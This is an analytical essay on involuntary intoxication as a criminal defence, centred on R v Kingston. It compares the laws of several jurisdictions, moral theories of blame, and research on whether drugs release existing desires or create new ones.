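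Previous experience counted against defendants too. In *United States v. Hensler*, a military court considered six episodes of misconduct by a woman who blamed a combination of medicines and alcohol. The court held that the trial judge should have given an instruction on involuntary intoxication for the first episode, but not for the other five, because by then she knew how the combination affected her.

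### The Australian code

Section 8.5 of Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code, which governs federal offences, is the most generous of the four rules. A person is not criminally responsible if their conduct "was as a result of intoxication that was not self-induced". The section does not mention insanity, reason, or capacity for self-control. It is a true excuse, like duress, so proof of intent does not defeat it.

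According to the Attorney-General's Department, the drafters based the federal provision partly on the Court of Appeal's ruling in Kingston, which the House of Lords overturned. They did not copy the test in Queensland's code, which excuses an involuntarily intoxicated person only if the intoxication affects his mind in one of the ways that would count as insanity. The federal drafters required a causal link but no such effect on the mind.

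They did not define the link. The department's guide suggests that judges might borrow a test from elsewhere in the Code and ask whether the intoxication *substantially contributed* to the offence. A footnote in the guide adds that a substantial contribution is arguably too little for a complete defence. Suppose a spiked drink makes a man slightly less careful about other people's property, and he pockets a phone that he would have left alone when sober. The drink contributed, perhaps substantially, but he had nearly all his ordinary self-control and could have used it. Husak objects to excusing such people on the ground that their intoxication is only a cause of what they did, not an excuse for it, and Tiffany accepts this objection.

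The section is narrower in practice than its wording. A judge will keep the defence from the jury unless there is adequate evidence for it, which, according to the guide, will nearly always mean expert testimony. The defendant also puts his character in issue, because he implies that the conduct was out of character and would not have happened without the drug. His past record may then help to decide the case. The guide reports that defendants have used the defence for impulsive violence, damage to property and theft.

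### Kingston's story under each test

If Kingston's story was true, Penn drugged the coffee, and Kingston knew what he was doing and intended to do it, but would have controlled his desires without the drug. The four tests give different answers on these facts.

| Law | What the court has to decide | Standing | Result for Kingston |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: *R v Kingston* | Whether he formed the intent that the offence requires | In force as case law | Guilty; the drug can reduce his sentence |
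| Scotland: *Ross v HM Advocate* | Whether the drug caused a total alienation of reason in relation to the crime | In force as case law | Guilty; the drug can reduce his sentence |
| United States: Model Penal Code, section 2.08(4) | Whether he lacked substantial capacity to appreciate the wrongfulness of his conduct or to conform it to the law | A model; binding only where a state has adopted it | Uncertain; it depends on how much self-control he had left |
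| Australia: Commonwealth Criminal Code, section 8.5 | Whether his conduct resulted from intoxication that was not self-induced | In force for federal offences | Probably not guilty |

The American result is uncertain because showing that Kingston would have resisted without the drug does not establish how far he was able to resist with it. A prosecutor could point to the tape, on which Kingston was alert enough to wonder whether Penn had put something in his coffee. The defence could reply that a man may notice his self-control slipping without being able to do much about it. The jury would need expert evidence about the drug.

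The Australian result is hypothetical in another way, because a state would normally prosecute an indecent assault under its own law. If we use section 8.5 only as a test, Kingston's story fits it well, since the drug made the difference between resisting and giving in. The main difficulty would be his character. He admitted to paedophile inclinations, which a prosecutor would call characteristic of him. But Tiffany says he had not acted on them before. If that is right, his habit of restraint was as much part of his character as the desire, and the assault was out of character in the sense that matters for the defence.

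### Where Brooks's procedure leaves him

Brooks proposes that English courts ask six questions in order. The first is whether the offence requires proof of fault. If it doesn't, involuntary intoxication is generally irrelevant, although a defendant in a state of automatism may still have a defence. The second is whether the defendant had a "disease of the mind", in which case the law of insanity applies. The third is whether he already had the mens rea before the intoxication.

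The remaining questions concern how he came to take the substance. If he took it for a proper medical purpose and as instructed, the intoxication is involuntary. Otherwise, it is involuntary if he did not know that he was taking an intoxicant. If he did know, he must show that he could not have appreciated the risk. Brooks finds authority for that exception only for morphine and Valium, and thinks it may be out of date because people now know more about what such drugs do.

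On his own account, Kingston reaches the fifth question of Brooks's procedure. Indecent assault required fault, and nobody suggested that he had a disease of the mind. He had paedophilic desires before he drank the coffee, but desire is not intent, so those desires should not stop him at the third question. He had not taken the drug as medicine, and he did not know it was in the coffee. The procedure therefore classifies him as involuntarily intoxicated.

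The classification does not help Kingston, because it is only evidence towards a defence. He was not an automaton, and the jury was sure of his intent, so he has no defence for the evidence to support. His defence therefore fails at the last question, when a court asks what his intoxication proves. Brooks agrees with Lord Mustill on irresistible impulses, and would not excuse one just because a drug caused it.

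The procedure also helps Kingston compared with other victims, because he had been drinking coffee. On Brooks's reading of the current English rule, a woman who knowingly drinks a glass of wine is *voluntarily* intoxicated even if somebody has added a powerful hallucinogen. Talock, with her vodka punch, would have the same difficulty. Ross had knowingly drunk lager, but the Scottish court did not hold that against him.

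### Proposals for reform

The English and Irish law reform bodies both reported on intoxication in 1995, the English first. The English body recommended that where the prosecution alleges intention, knowledge or dishonesty, the jury should consider any evidence of intoxication in deciding whether the defendant had that state of mind. For other mental elements, such as recklessness, the court should treat a *voluntarily* intoxicated defendant as having been aware of whatever he would have noticed sober. Under these rules, Kingston's jury would have considered the drug when deciding whether he intended the assault, as the trial judge had already told them to do.

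That November, the Irish Law Reform Commission recommended legislation providing that self-induced intoxication is never a defence and that involuntary intoxication always is, "on the lines indicated in the judgement in *R. v. Kingston*". The report cites the House of Lords judgment and discusses Lord Mustill by name, so this should not be read as an endorsement of Lord Taylor's judgment, which did create a defence. The commissioners confined the defence to people incapable of forming an intent, so it would not help a disinhibited defendant.

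They also put the idea another way, saying that the defence would arise only where the circumstances *created* the offence and did not merely *facilitate* it. They seem to have thought the two wordings were equivalent, but they aren't quite. A drug that gave a man an entirely new desire might fairly be said to have created the offence, even though he could still form an intent. He would have a defence under the second wording but not the first. Kingston would have no defence under either, since he said that the drug had released a desire he already had.

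The commissioners also adopted an English proposal about medicines. It would treat intoxication as involuntary if the person took the substance solely as medicine and either did not know it might make him aggressive or uncontrollable, or was following medical advice. According to a later summary by the Law Reform Commission, its recommendations became part of the work programme of a committee on codifying Irish criminal law.

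The English proposals fared worse. The Law Commission attached a draft Bill to its 1995 report, but no government presented it to Parliament, and in 1998 the Home Office dismissed it as unnecessarily complex. The Commission tried again in January 2009 with a new draft Bill that it hoped would meet this criticism. The new Bill dealt mainly with voluntary intoxication but would have helped some people whose drinks had been spiked. Brooks explains that a court would have compared what the defendant knowingly drank with what somebody else had added, and could have treated the intoxication as involuntary if the amount he knowingly drank was insignificant.

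The government rejected the 2009 recommendations too. They would have made the law more lenient towards Talock than towards Kingston, for whom the report suggested only a lighter sentence, as Lord Mustill had.

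## Whether a disinhibited person deserves blame

When the Law Commission proposed only a lighter sentence for a man in Kingston's position, it assumed that he deserved some blame, though less than a sober man who did the same thing. We cannot tell from the legal meaning of *mens rea* whether that assumption is right. To consider the moral question, we can assume that Kingston's story was true and that the drug made it much harder for him to hold back but left him some power to stop, since a man without that power would be more than disinhibited.

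### The argument from fair opportunity

The natural argument in Kingston's favour is that a person deserves blame for an act only to the extent that he had a fair opportunity to do something else. The drug reduced Kingston's opportunity, and he did not cause the reduction, so he deserves proportionately less blame.

The claim about fair opportunity is attractive because it explains why people judge a starving thief more gently than a well-fed one. The starving man could have left the bread alone, but it would have been much harder for him. But how much resistance we can fairly expect depends partly on what the victim stands to lose. A strong urge largely excuses breaking a diet but barely excuses assaulting an unconscious boy. A drug might therefore give a man a decent excuse for swearing at his host, but a very poor one for what Kingston did.

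Some philosophers reject the claim because they think blame depends on the *quality of a person's will*, roughly how much he cares about other people's rights and interests, whether or not he could have cared more. Tiffany notes that they may deny that blame requires the kind of control that Kingston may have lacked. He takes an example from the philosopher Manuel Vargas that seems to support them. Jeff, a middle-aged manager, is callous when he dismisses employees. At fifteen he set out to become a jerk to impress girls in his class, and he succeeded. Most people would blame him for his callousness even if he can no longer appreciate the reasons to be kind, as the example supposes.

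The example works only if Jeff has lost that ability, and Tiffany is inclined to doubt it. A man who is rude out of habit can usually manage some politeness when his boss walks in. If Jeff can do that, he has a fair opportunity to treat his staff better and doesn't take it.

Whether the drug reduced Kingston's opportunity depends on how it affected him. It might have strengthened his desire or weakened his ability to act on his concern for the boy, either of which would have made it harder to stop. But it might instead have weakened the concern itself, in which case he could have stopped as easily as before but saw less reason to. In all these cases he would not have done it sober, so that fact alone cannot establish that he had less opportunity.

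The argument should also ask whether the defendant was at *fault* for losing control, not just whether he *caused* the loss. *What are Intoxicated Offenders Responsible for?* (Dimock, 2010) describes the Canadian case of Brenton, who shared a marijuana cigarette with his landlady because he wanted to relax before bed. He had smoked marijuana before without trouble, but this time he went into a state of automatism and assaulted her. The judge rejected his argument that the intoxication was in effect involuntary, because he had knowingly taken an intoxicant. Dimock complains that Canadian courts in practice find fault whenever someone consumes something that people reasonably know to be intoxicating. Brenton caused his own condition but could not have predicted it, and morally he looks much more like a man whose drink was spiked than like a habitual drunk.

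Tiffany imagines two other versions of Kingston who would be at fault. One takes the drug to lower his inhibitions so that he can abuse the boy, and is as blameworthy as a sober offender. The other drinks something he knows can disinhibit him, which is careless in a man with his desires, but doesn't know there is a boy in the next room. Tiffany would hold this second man responsible for the harm because he was negligent, but not as if he had planned it. By his own account, the real Kingston was not careless either.

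With that correction, the argument is fairly good. But it makes blame proportional to opportunity, so it supports a complete excuse only when the drug left the person no fair opportunity to stop. If the person could still have stopped, it supports reduced blame.

### Choice, capacity and character

In *Culpability, Kingston and the Law Commission*, Crosby (2010) uses the case to compare two theories of why the state may hold a person culpable. Choice theorists blame people who knowingly choose to break the law. Crosby says they would not excuse Kingston, even though outside factors had made it extremely difficult for him to choose to refrain.

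Choice theory has the advantage that a jury can usually tell whether somebody acted knowingly and on purpose. But it treats a man who gives in after a desperate struggle the same as one who gives in without resisting. Many choice theorists soften this result by adding that a choice counts only if the person had the capacity and a fair opportunity to choose differently. This is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on how much capacity Kingston had left.

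Capacity theorists start from that question, and by capacity they mean reasons-responsiveness. Kingston did not deny that he was aware of his actions, but Tiffany thinks he arguably lacked the ability to make his will conform to the reasons against them.

The word "arguably" matters here because Tiffany claims only that there is enough reason to doubt Kingston's control. Later in the paper, he says that offenders whose intoxication falls short of automatism probably have too much control to be excused. He is mainly discussing people who got themselves drunk, but if he is right about their control, the same should be true of Kingston's. His theory therefore explains what would excuse Kingston but gives little reason to think that Kingston met the condition.

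Horder (1993), in *Pleading Involuntary Lack of Capacity*, considers the wider class of defendants who lacked the capacity for free agency through no fault of their own. He argues that English law deals badly with the variety of such cases because it offers only the "blunt instrument" of acquittal for automatism, insane or otherwise. In his view, some kinds of incapacity should excuse a defendant fully and others only partly.

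Horder also warns against treating everything that is hard to stop as a loss of control. Fidgeting and absent-minded whistling are hard to give up only because they are so trivial that people start again without thinking. An addict, by contrast, lacks what Horder calls *evaluative control*, roughly the power to bring his conduct into line with his own judgment of it. Kingston's claim must be that he lacked this control, not merely that he slipped into the assault without reflecting.

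If a knock at the door of Penn's flat would have made Kingston stop at once, he still had the power to stop, even though he had not used it for the boy's sake. But a sudden fright may stop a drugged man when a moral reason doesn't, so stopping for the knock would show that he had some self-control left without showing that he had a normal amount.

Crosby concludes that only *character theory*, which ties blame to what an act reveals about the person, could excuse Kingston, on the ground that he acted "out of character". Even then, she claims only that his act did not deserve the *full* censure and punishment of the criminal law, which leaves room for some. The legal scholar G. R. Sullivan seems to agree. The Attorney-General's Department lists a 1994 article of his among those welcoming a defence like the one the Court of Appeal had created for Kingston, and Husak (2012), in *Intoxicants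 and Culpability*, cites his 1996 essay *Making Excuses* as defending a version of character theory.

The theory helps Kingston only if his record of restraint is better evidence of his character than his desires are. Even then, acting out of character can't be enough for an excuse. A scrupulous bookkeeper who steals once while sober has acted out of character but has no excuse. The drug must therefore matter for some further reason, and the obvious one is that it damaged Kingston's capacity for restraint.

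More generally, Sewell (2025), in *Character and culpability*, argues against theories that people are blameworthy because their acts "manifest" a defect of character. Such theories need a coherent account of manifestation, and Sewell finds none of the available ones satisfactory, partly because some classify cases wrongly. Kingston's case shows why an account is hard to give, because the assault expressed one long-standing feature of him and went against another.

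### Husak's objection

Husak doubts that intoxication usually leaves people ignorant of what they are doing. His example is a drunk driver swerving across the centre line, who presumably knows that he is swerving and that it is dangerous. Husak finds it more plausible that drink makes the driver care more about his own interests and less about everyone else's.

But people blame reckless offenders for caring too little about others. The drink may well have caused the driver's lack of concern, but as the legal theorist Stephen Morse puts it, in a line Husak quotes, "a cause is just a cause". Other offenders can also point to an earlier event that made them hasty, greedy or distracted, and nobody excuses them for it.

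The idea that "the drug did it" faces a strong objection. If the drug made Kingston indifferent to the boy, the indifference was still his while it lasted, and he could have stopped but didn't.

Husak is more cautious about applying his account to cases like Kingston's. He offers it as a theory of recklessness and doubts that it covers people who act purposely, as Kingston did. That doubt does little to help Kingston, since a man who deliberately uses a boy for his own gratification shows no more concern for him than a man who ignores a risk to him. More importantly, Husak means his argument to apply to *voluntary* intoxication. He shares the common intuition that people are less culpable when someone else has intoxicated them, and regards defending it as one of the hardest problems in the subject.

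Husak's tentative defence relies on the difference between what a person does and what others do to him. In Alfred Hitchcock's film *North by Northwest*, villains force drink into Cary Grant's character and put him, barely conscious, behind the wheel of a car. Husak also imagines a law-abiding man who becomes homicidal after a mad scientist forcibly implants an electrode in his brain. He thinks no legal system would ignore the electrode. Yet he isn't certain that every clear case of involuntary intoxication resembles the electrode case, or even that the intuition needs defending.

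The best way to answer his objection is to accept that causes do not excuse and argue that incapacity does. An electrode that made its victim slightly more irritable would not excuse a murder, even though the scientist would have implanted it just as wickedly. The homicidal man has an excuse if the electrode stopped him from using his own judgment to control what he did. Similarly, Kingston has a claim to be excused if he still cared about the boy but the drug had weakened his ability to act on that concern. If the drug only made him stop caring, his claim is much weaker. He could fairly say that the indifference was temporary and that he never endorsed it, but this is mostly evidence of what he is normally like.

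Husak gives another reason not to excuse Kingston. Probably only a few people who were secretly drugged would go on to commit the crime in question, so we learn something significant about a defendant who does. That is true, but what we learn depends on whom we compare the defendant with. Most people have no desire to assault a sleeping boy, so their good behaviour under the drug is little evidence of self-control. It would be fairer to compare Kingston with people who share his desires and normally resist them. If most of them would have resisted after the same dose, his failure reflects badly on his restraint. If most would have given in, it mainly shows that he had the desire, which was never supposed to be the basis of the moral case against him. There is no evidence in the case to show which is true.

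### Why a drug and not a bad temper?

If incapacity excuses a person, it is hard to see why its source should matter. Suppose a second man's self-control is as weak as Kingston's, but the cause is his temperament or thirty hours without sleep. It seems arbitrary to excuse Kingston and blame the second man. Lord Mustill raised the legal version of this problem when he noted that the law does not excuse irresistible impulses that come from within. A court can rely on that rule, but a moral judgment also requires deciding whether the rule is fair.

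A common answer is that a man's temperament, unlike a drug, belongs to him. Horder discusses a man who, when asked why he had spanked a young girl, could say only that he had a fetish. Horder holds him responsible even if the act was undesired and puzzling to him, because it relates to a moral character for which he is responsible. Horder also cites the legal philosopher Michael Moore's view that people are ordinarily responsible for their characters simply because their characters make them who they are.

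This answer becomes uncomfortable when circumstances have clearly shaped a person's character. Horder mentions a young man from a society torn by sectarian violence who deliberately killed somebody for causing distress to his family. The man claimed that growing up there had prevented him from developing a mature regard for the sanctity of life. His outlook was certainly part of him, but he hadn't chosen his surroundings, just as Kingston hadn't chosen to have his coffee drugged. Fatigue raises a different difficulty because it isn't part of anyone's character, yet most people make only a small allowance for it.

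A better answer is that the opportunity to avoid doing wrong extends over time. A man with a violent temper has usually had years to learn to leave the room, stay away from certain people or get help. A nurse at the end of a double shift knows that she is tired and can ask a colleague to deal with a patient who is irritating her. Someone whose drink was spiked has no such warning, so he loses both part of his self-control and the chance to plan around that loss. This is a reason to treat him more leniently that doesn't depend on someone else having wronged him or on people choosing their temperaments.

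The opportunity to prevent a loss of control won't separate all the cases. A man who took every reasonable precaution against his temper but was still overwhelmed by it had no more opportunity than the drugged man, and should get the same allowance. Kingston may also have had a little warning, because on the tape he asked Penn whether there was something in the coffee. It is unclear how much he could have done about that suspicion while drowsy.

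If the two men lost control to the same degree, the consistent course is to blame both less. But many offenders have poor self-control through no fault of their own, and if that excused them completely, we could blame very few people for impulsive wrongs. Treating the two men alike is much easier to accept if impaired self-control usually reduces blame without removing it.

### Four variations on the case

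The theories come apart more clearly if the drug changes.

In the first variation, the drug makes restraint only slightly harder, but enough that Kingston acts on a desire he would otherwise have resisted. In the second, its effect is so strong that nobody with his desires could hold back. In the third, the drug leaves a man's self-control intact but gives him a sexual interest in children that he never had before, and he acts on it. In the fourth, a man with no such interest drinks the same drugged coffee as Kingston, sees the boy and goes home.

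The man who goes home has done nothing to deserve blame on any theory. The others compare with Kingston as follows.

| Case | Choice theory | Capacity theory | Character theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston's own story | Full blame | Less blame, depending on how much control he had left | Less blame, perhaps none, if his restraint defines him more than his desire |
| A mild drug that tips the balance | Full blame | Nearly full blame | Less blame, perhaps none, if the act was out of character |
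| A drug that nobody could resist | Blame, unless a choice requires a real alternative | No blame | Little or no blame |
| A drug that creates the desire but leaves self-control intact | Full blame | Full blame, or slightly less | Little or no blame |

The mild drug case separates what caused a man to act from what he was able to do. In *The Intoxication Defence*, Ferguson (2012) recommends that Canada adopt a "lessened inhibitions defence", which would acquit an involuntarily intoxicated person who would not otherwise have committed the offence. Like the Australian rule, this defence requires only a causal link, so it would acquit the man with the mild drug outright. It seems too generous as a moral test, because a bad night's sleep or an insulting phone call can also determine whether someone commits an offence.

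There is much less disagreement about the irresistible drug. Even Husak's argument that the crime is a significant fact about the defendant is much weaker here, because everyone with the same desire would have done the same. A choice theorist who still wants to blame him has to say that a person can deserve blame for failing to do what nobody in his position could have done. Choice theorists who require a real alternative don't have to say this, but that requirement commits them to the capacity theorist's condition.

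Capacity and character theorists disagree most sharply about the man with the new desire. A character theorist can say that neither the desire nor the act had anything to do with who he was before, so he has a better excuse than Kingston, who already had his desire. A capacity theorist will reply that many people have desires they must never act on, and that this man had a normal ability to resist his. On this view, Kingston has the better excuse, if anything, because the drug damaged his restraint. The man with the new desire might still deserve a small allowance because he had no practice resisting it.

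The capacity theorist is more convincing about blame here, because the man knew that the boy could not consent and stayed although he was able to leave. The assault would still be very poor evidence of what he had been like the week before, and anyone deciding whether to trust him once the drug had worn off should take account of that.

The man who drank the same coffee and went home may have lost as much self-control as Kingston did, without anything to test it. Comparing the two men shows that Kingston's desire helps explain the assault. It doesn't show that the other man was better at restraining himself, or that Kingston was at fault for the drug's effect on him.

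### Blaming him less

Capacity theory gives the most plausible account of these cases. It explains why a drug that creates an irresistible impulse excuses a person, while a mild one hardly does, and it allows a reply to Husak that doesn't treat every cause as an excuse. It supports reduced blame for a disinhibited person, who by definition keeps some power to stop. The seriousness of Kingston's assault limits the reduction in his case, because even a man who found it hard to resist should have made an enormous effort not to commit it.

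Reduced blame doesn't make the wrong less serious. The boy suffered the same assault whatever Penn put in the coffee. He would be entitled to resent a man who could have stopped, but would have less reason to if the man could not.

Courts cannot easily express these degrees of responsibility in a criminal verdict. Horder would give judges a wider range of remedies for involuntary lack of capacity, like the powers they gained in 1991 over defendants acquitted on grounds of insanity. A court could then recognise that a defendant was not fully responsible without simply releasing him, though it would still have to estimate how much control he had kept.

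## Whether drugs release desires or create them

Kingston's defence depended on the idea that he had a standing desire and a restraint that normally held it back, and that the drug acted only on the restraint. How much control he kept and what the assault showed about him both depend on whether drugs work this way.

Researchers could not ethically test this account on men with Kingston's desires. Most of the evidence concerns alcohol, which experimenters can give to volunteers in measured doses. Alcohol and Valium both strengthen the action of GABA, the main chemical that brain cells use to reduce one another's activity, so the comparison is reasonable. But a finding about one drug may not hold for the other.

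Crime figures are of limited use in answering this question. In *Drunk, dangerous and delusional*, Crombag, Child and Sullivan (2020) cite a survey in which 52% of victims of violence in England and Wales thought their attacker was intoxicated. They regard the correlation between drugs and crime as robust but the causal relationship as poorly understood. Heavy drinkers may be violent for other reasons, and drinking and fighting may coincide partly because both often happen late at night.

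### Weakened inhibition

On the simplest account, alcohol weakens a person's ability to stop himself. Psychologists often measure this ability with the *stop-signal task*. A volunteer presses a key as fast as possible whenever something appears on a screen. On some trials a second signal follows a moment later, and he has to try to cancel the press. By varying the delay between the two signals, the experimenter can estimate how long the volunteer needs to stop.

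Alcohol doses of 0.4 to 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight tended to lengthen that time in the earlier experiments summarized in *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition* (2020), though the findings were mixed. For a man of 75 kilograms, those doses are very roughly one and a half to three and a half pints of ordinary beer.

The researchers then randomly assigned 111 people to a moderate dose of alcohol, a placebo or a control group. Alcohol did not make people slower to stop on the stop-signal task, and women who drank it stopped slightly faster. But it did impair performance on a second task, in which people decided for themselves whether and when to stop. The second task is closer to Kingston's situation, since nobody gave him a signal to stop. However, a player loses nothing by giving up a laboratory game, which makes it very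 different from resisting a sexual desire.

If a drug simply weakens inhibition, intoxicated behaviour reveals the impulses a person normally holds back, though it hides his habit of holding them back. This account also predicts that intoxicated people will be less restrained whatever is going on around them, but that prediction has held up poorly.

### Narrowed attention

In *Alcohol Myopia* (1990), the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed that alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most prominent. After six pints, a man who has just been insulted may notice only the insult, whereas sober he would also notice the policeman across the road and think about having to explain himself to his wife.

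Steele and Lillian Southwick had already found evidence for something like this in *Alcohol and social behavior I* (1985), which combined 34 studies of 12 kinds of social behaviour. They sorted the tests by *inhibitory conflict*, meaning whether people felt strong pressure both to act and to hold back. Drinkers behaved only a tenth of a standard deviation more extremely than sober people when conflict was low, but a full standard deviation more extremely when it was high. If the scores follow a bell curve, a full standard deviation means that the average drinker was more extreme than about 84% of sober people. The effect of conflict grew with the dose of alcohol.

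This partly supports Kingston. By his own account, he had both a strong desire and strong reasons not to act on it, and alcohol changes behaviour most in people with this kind of conflict. *Why Some but Not Others?* (2025), a paper on alcohol and sexual risk-taking, uses the same model.

However, if alcohol works by narrowing attention, it should sometimes make people more restrained. Peter Giancola and Michelle Corman tested this in *Alcohol and Aggression* (2007), using a game in which volunteers exchanged mild electric shocks with a fictitious opponent. Drinkers who also had to remember four items in order became less aggressive than a placebo group, presumably because the memory task took up attention they would otherwise have given to the provocation. Easier and harder memory tasks did not have this effect, so the support is narrower than the main result suggests. Still, a drug that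 only released aggression should not make people less aggressive than a placebo does.

Sexual behaviour offers another test. MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000), in *Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use*, pointed out that if alcohol simply disinhibited people, their intentions would be riskier in any setting, whereas if it caused myopia, the effect would depend on the setting. *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment* (2014) summarises experiments that favour myopia. Drinkers were more willing than sober people to have unprotected sex when what stood out was that a partner seemed trustworthy, but less willing when something reminded them that they had no condom. Alcohol also made people more anxious if they were facing a speech and less anxious if they had art slides to rate. The review *Alcohol Myopia Revisited* (2010) extends the model to drink-driving, overeating and suicide.

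On this account, a drunken act shows that the person had some impulse to respond to what was in front of him, but not that the impulse was stronger, or more truly his, than the considerations he lost sight of. Penn's invitation and the sleeping boy stood out in the flat. If the boy had woken and cried out, the same narrowed attention might have made Kingston stop.

### Learned expectation

On both accounts, the chemical itself causes the change in behavior. The anthropologists Craig MacAndrew and Robert Edgerton challenged that assumption in *Drunken Comportment* (1969), a survey of drinking in many societies. In some, people drank themselves unconscious without becoming violent or sexually reckless. MacAndrew and Edgerton concluded that people learn from their society how drunks behave, and that many societies treat drunkenness as "time out" from ordinary rules.

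American beliefs about how alcohol affects behavior have changed. In *Alcohol and Disinhibition*, a conference volume that the US alcohol research institute NIAAA published in 1983, the sociologist Robin Room mentions historical evidence that eighteenth-century Americans thought alcohol made people clumsy. The belief that it made them vicious came in the nineteenth century. Room calls the familiar claim that alcohol depresses the "higher centers of the brain" pseudo-scientific.

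If drunkenness is an accepted excuse, people have a reason to use it. *Intoxication and bad behaviour* (Room, 2001) reports that pretending to be drunk is fairly widespread, especially by the weaker party to a dispute and by young people where older people hold power. Room also notes that some societies liken intoxication to possession by spirits, and he sees a rationalistic version of this in Canadian decisions that treat extreme intoxication as similar to automatism.

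In a *balanced placebo design*, experimenters vary what people drink independently of what they think they have drunk, to separate the effects of alcohol from those of belief. In *A message in a bottle* (2008), researchers gave 116 men either no alcohol or enough to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.05% or 0.1%, and led each man to believe he had drunk one of three amounts. An accomplice behaved aggressively towards each man, who then chose how much hot sauce and salt the accomplice would have to taste. Men who believed they had drunk more alcohol chose larger amounts, while the amount they had really drunk made no difference. Men with aggressive dispositions also chose larger amounts.

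This experiment is relevant to spiked drinks because some of the men had drunk more than they thought. If expectation alone caused disinhibition, a secret drug should not disinhibit anyone, since the victim doesn't know that he has an excuse or a role to play. Kingston's remark about the coffee shows that he suspected something, but suspecting that he had been given a sedative is not obviously the same as expecting to lose sexual restraint.

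Expectation probably doesn't fully explain alcohol's effect on aggression. The experiment had only about 13 men in each of its nine conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of alcohol itself. Across many other experiments, people who drink alcohol are on average more aggressive than people who drink a placebo. Steele and Southwick also found that beliefs about alcohol did not explain their result. *Harmful Alcohol Use*, an overview from 2003, suggests that the drug and the expectation may work together, but that even then they make people aggressive only when other factors are present.

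On the expectation account, a drunken act may reveal what a person has learned to do when drunk, or what he thinks he can get away with. That can be quite informative about him, but it does not reveal a desire he had been holding back.

### What observers see in drinkers

In *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports*, Rachel Winograd and colleagues (2017) tested whether outsiders can see a different personality in someone who is drunk. They brought 156 people to a laboratory in groups of three or four friends. Half drank vodka and Sprite, in amounts meant to produce a blood alcohol level of about 0.09%, and the others drank plain Sprite. The friends were then recorded on video as they worked through puzzles and discussion questions, and between 5 and 17 trained raters assessed each person from the recordings.

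The drinkers thought they had changed a good deal, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personality May Change When You Drink, But Less Than You Think*. They described themselves as more extraverted and emotionally stable, and less conscientious, agreeable and open to experience. The raters reliably saw a difference only in extraversion, rating drinkers as more sociable, assertive and active. In the doctoral thesis of the same title, Winograd adds that raters also saw less neuroticism on one of the three measures.

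Winograd thinks both sides were partly right, since drinkers may feel changes that nobody else can see. She and her colleagues also could not rule out that people described how they expected to be when drunk. Either way, a man's own report that a drug transformed him is weak evidence of how he behaved.

The experiment provides little evidence about temptation, though. Solving puzzles with friends involves hardly any inhibitory conflict, and Steele and Southwick's analysis would predict small changes in that situation. The experiment also compared averages, so a few people might have changed a lot without affecting the overall result.

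### Disinhibition on Valium

Valium is one of the *benzodiazepines*, a class of drugs that doctors prescribe for anxiety, insomnia and seizures. They usually make people calm and sleepy, and they can stop new memories from forming. Kingston's drowsiness and memory loss would therefore be ordinary effects of the drug, but a loss of sexual restraint would be unusual.

Doctors report *paradoxical reactions*, in which a patient becomes agitated, hostile or disinhibited on a drug meant to calm him. *Paradoxical Reactions to Benzodiazepines*, a review by Mancuso, Tanzi and Gabay (2004), puts the frequency at less than 1% of patients. Much of the evidence comes from case reports, which are hard to interpret because an anxious or sleepless patient may become agitated without the drug.

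The risk seems to be much higher in some groups. In a small placebo-controlled trial, Gardner and Cowdry (1985) gave alprazolam, another benzodiazepine, to patients with borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves impulsive behaviour. Seven of 12 patients had serious episodes of lost control on the drug, compared with one of 13 on placebo. The trial is good evidence that the reaction exists. But the patients already had trouble with self-control, so we can learn little from it about a man who, by his own account, had long managed his desires.

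A low average rate doesn't prove that Kingston's story was false, because a court only hears from people for whom something went wrong. But given that low rate, finding Valium in his coffee would have left most of the story unproved. The drug might instead have made him easier to lead without specifically releasing a desire, since a sedated man might go along with a suggestion because objecting takes effort. Penn had supposedly said that he used Valium to make boys compliant, but no evidence in the case shows whether it had that effect on Kingston.

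### Urges that look new

Other drugs seem to give people urges they did not have before. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease and restless legs with *dopamine agonists*, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine. Some patients who take these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 2010) measured how common this is among 3,090 patients at 46 centres in the United States and Canada. Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these four problems, compared with 6.9% of the others. The researchers did not assign the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But patients often recover when a doctor reduces the dose or stops the drug, which makes a causal effect much more likely.

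When a retired accountant takes up slot machines at seventy and loses interest once he changes his tablets, the drug appears to have created the desire. But he may always have had a slight taste for gambling, too weak for anyone to notice, which the drug strengthened. That would help explain why most patients on these drugs do not develop a gambling problem, and why Weintraub and colleagues found it more often in younger patients, smokers and people with a family history of such problems.

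In the case that most resembles Kingston's, described by Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow (2003), a 40-year-old schoolteacher began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. The evening before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan showed a large tumour affecting the right orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that contributes to judgment and impulse control. After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges disappeared. Months later, the headaches came back and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and surgeons operated a second time.

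The behaviour returned when the tumour did, which is strong evidence that the tumour was a cause but weaker evidence that it *created* the desire. The man reported no earlier attraction to children, but he had been interested in pornography since adolescence. He also knew that what he was doing was wrong. Burns and Swerdlow interpreted his behaviour mainly as a loss of impulse control. That would fit either an existing attraction that he had never acted on, and perhaps never admitted to himself, or a new one that he lacked the impulse control to resist.

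Behaviour alone can't show whether a drug releases desires or creates them. Suppose we could put numbers on a man's urge and his restraint, and that he acts whenever the urge is stronger. With an urge of 3 and a restraint of 5, he does nothing. He will act if a drug cuts his restraint to 2, but also if it leaves his restraint at 5 and raises his urge to 6. In both cases he behaves well before the drug, badly on it and well again afterwards, so an observer can tell only that the urge became stronger than the restraint, not which of them changed.

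The claim that a drug released a desire also depends on what counts as already having one. A drug acts on an existing brain, so every drug-induced urge depends on something that was there before. If any such susceptibility counts as a hidden desire, then every drug-induced urge is a released desire, and the claim is uninformative about any particular person. It is informative only if it means that the person was already drawn to the thing in some way that could have appeared without the drug.

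The best evidence of whether a drug released a desire or created it must come from outside the drugged episode, such as what the person said, sought out or fantasised about beforehand. Kingston's case is unusually clear because he admitted his inclinations, and the assault adds little to that admission as evidence of the desire. If the schoolteacher had kept a diary in his thirties describing an attraction to children, it would be better evidence of whether his desire was new than any brain scan.

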